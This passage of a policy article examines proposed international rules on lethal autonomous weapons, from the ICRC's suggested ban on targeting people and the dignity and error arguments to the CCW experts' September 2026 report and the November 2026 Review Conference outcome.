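| Limit area, duration and scale | Judgments that go out of date, and one flaw that causes many strikes | A weapon guards a crossroads for 45 days after one activation |
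| Use weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | False positives where lawful targets are rare | Most of a detector's flags in a town are wrong |
| Require supervision and a way to intervene or switch the weapon off | Repetition of a mistake that nobody foresaw | An operator stops the drones after the first strike on a man with crutches |

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives exact wording for two of these rules. The ban on targeting people would cover any lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain lawful even though it kills their crews, because its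 profile represents the vehicle. Motorcycles, which soldiers in Ukraine also use in attacks, would be harder to classify, because a profile of a motorcycle with its rider might or might not count as representing a person.

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia would have broken several of these rules. It was reportedly searching for propane tanks, which are not military by nature, in a city full of civilians, and no operator could call it off. The ban on targeting people would not have applied to it, but would have covered the quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly sent towards Bakhmut.

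Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature also makes them less useful to an army. In Ukraine, where civilian vans carry troops, an army could still attack the vans with piloted drones, but not with autonomous weapons, even on a road that no civilian has used for months.

None of these rules would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. People approved that strike, and the ICRC's proposals do not cover the databases and decision-support systems that armies use to choose targets.

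### The argument from error

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about civilians and also about soldiers who surrender or are wounded, because a soldier's status can change between the weapon's activation and its strike.

The main objection, which Nathan Wood's work suggests, is that a ban would forbid even uses with few or no civilians nearby, such as on an open front line. It would also rule out the small drone in Wood's hypothetical headquarters case, even though that drone would kill fewer civilians than a bomb.

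But under the ban, the commander could still use the drone instead of the bomb, as long as an operator could approve its targets. The comparison between the autonomous drone and the bomb therefore matters only when jamming cuts the link or there is no time for approval. This happens in war, so the ban would sometimes lead an army to use a cruder weapon or let enemy soldiers escape.

A rule narrower than a ban could allow autonomous attacks on people only after an army has shown that its weapon recognises surrender and injury, and only for minutes at a time in places without civilians. Armies would give up less than under a ban, but the rule would depend on test results that no army has published and on each commander's judgment that no civilians are present. Even a place without civilians may hold medics and wounded soldiers.

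The ICRC also worries that states and armed groups could acquire or modify these weapons, and that police might use them. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so it does not permit killing someone merely for belonging to a group. A drone designed to attack anyone in a certain uniform would be unsuitable for policing even if it recognised the uniform perfectly.

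A ban would be easier to teach and harder to interpret loosely than a permission with several conditions, but it would be difficult to verify. A drone that follows a person its pilot has selected needs much the same detector as one that selects people itself, and the two may differ only in a software setting. Inspectors might find the setting in a captured drone, but they could not tell from it what thousands of other drones were doing.

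### The argument from dignity

Some opponents would reject even a machine that never made a mistake. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that having an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses "a moral red line" and that better technology could not fix this. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should include a moment of human deliberation, and that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over people.

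The objection is to killing people because they fit a category. A weapon with a profile for "soldier", for example, kills a man because his outline and clothing match the profile, and nobody considers him as an individual or has the chance to show mercy.

Kevin Jon Heller responds in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that such arguments compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Drawing on psychological research, he argues that fear, anger and bias distort what real soldiers see and how they judge it, and that they may dehumanise the enemy long before they shoot. If so, a human decision gives the man in the trench much less respect than these arguments imply.

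This reply weakens the claim that human killing respects dignity, but not the claim that a person could choose not to kill. Soldiers sometimes decline to shoot an enemy they could lawfully kill, while a machine would do so only if someone had programmed it to.

The law of war is a larger problem for the dignity argument, because its status-based permission already allows killing by category. An artillery crew may shell a trench without knowing who is in it, so the men there die without being considered individually. Wood's view that only people can attack suggests a further reply, which is that if a drone struck the trench instead, the commander would still have decided to kill the soldiers, and the drone would have carried out that decision as a shell would.

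Defenders can answer that the law sometimes forbids a method even against people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, although a soldier may shoot the same enemy dead. States did not have to show that every use would harm civilians. But they banned those lasers because of the injury they cause. A bullet from an autonomous weapon causes the same injury as any other bullet, so the objection has to rest entirely on how the weapon came to fire.

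Whether that is enough depends on whether people are entitled to have someone decide about *them* before they are killed. Anyone who thinks they are should also be uneasy about much long-range bombardment, while anyone who doesn't will want evidence that autonomous targeting leads to worse outcomes. The arguments from error and misuse are a better basis for a treaty because governments can accept them without agreeing about dignity. Supporters who rely on those arguments would have to reconsider the ban if machines eventually recognise surrender and injury more reliably than soldiers do.

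### The UN experts' report of September 2026

States have discussed these questions for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

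Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting a few days later. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements include

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- confirmation that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions;
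- a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life; and
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this could cover parts of a network that are not weapons, such as a sensor whose data may contribute to a strike. States might then have to include those parts in their legal reviews of new weapons.

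In another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch distinguished between a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and a class of targets within which the system chooses what to strike. The text's description covers weapons that choose within a class. A drone told to attack "armed men" would therefore seem to be covered, while one sent against a particular platoon might not be. The second drone would still have to identify the platoon's members, so it could make some of the same mistakes.

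The July draft contained neither of the ICRC's two additions. Earlier versions had included the limit to military objectives by nature, but the group had removed it. The chair's summary of the final report mentions neither that limit nor a ban on targeting people.

The ICRC wanted to keep other safeguards in the draft, such as tests in realistic and variable conditions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft also called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human could assess whether an attack was lawful. Some of the detail was cut in the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment. France listed subjects still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits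 on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

Governments interpret even the agreed wording differently. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. A commander who activated a weapon and then lost contact with it could probably satisfy Turkey's reading, but under a stricter one might have given up control.

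Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states had already backed the experts' draft elements as a starting point, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

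### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the campaign's count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC wanted states to draft one within a year. Governments' positions in the autumn differed widely:

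| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new bans or restrictions; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Several more years of work on how existing law applies; proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Turkey | No legally binding instrument |
| India | More discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| China | Further development of rules, with a mandate acceptable to all |
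| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Switzerland | A legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| Austria | Negotiation of a protocol as soon as possible |

European states disagreed about binding rules. Britain resisted them, as did South Korea, Japan and Israel, according to a Politico report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ireland and Belgium wanted binding rules.

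Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to verify their targets. But it sets no threshold for doubt and does not say how long a weapon may operate after activation, so governments that agree on every existing rule can still disagree about whether a particular drone may be used. Supporters of a treaty also want to close what they see as gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines.

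On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda, and the talks had to continue informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty advocate, describes how the text changed in the last hours. A proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

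The states then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, with government experts reporting back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which lawful ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

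States have committed themselves to producing a text, but every member can still veto it. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people can therefore be included only if Russia and the United States accept it.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have done this before, when the CCW's members could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines in 1996. Those that wanted a ban negotiated a separate treaty and completed it in 1997. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. South Africa also wants to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it opposes moving the talks out of the CCW because it fears that separate processes would deepen the divisions between states.

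The mine treaty also shows how a ban can weaken when its members feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave it so they could use mines to defend themselves. If the same governments joined a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, they would give up another cheap way of stopping infantry, while Russia would remain free to use it against them.
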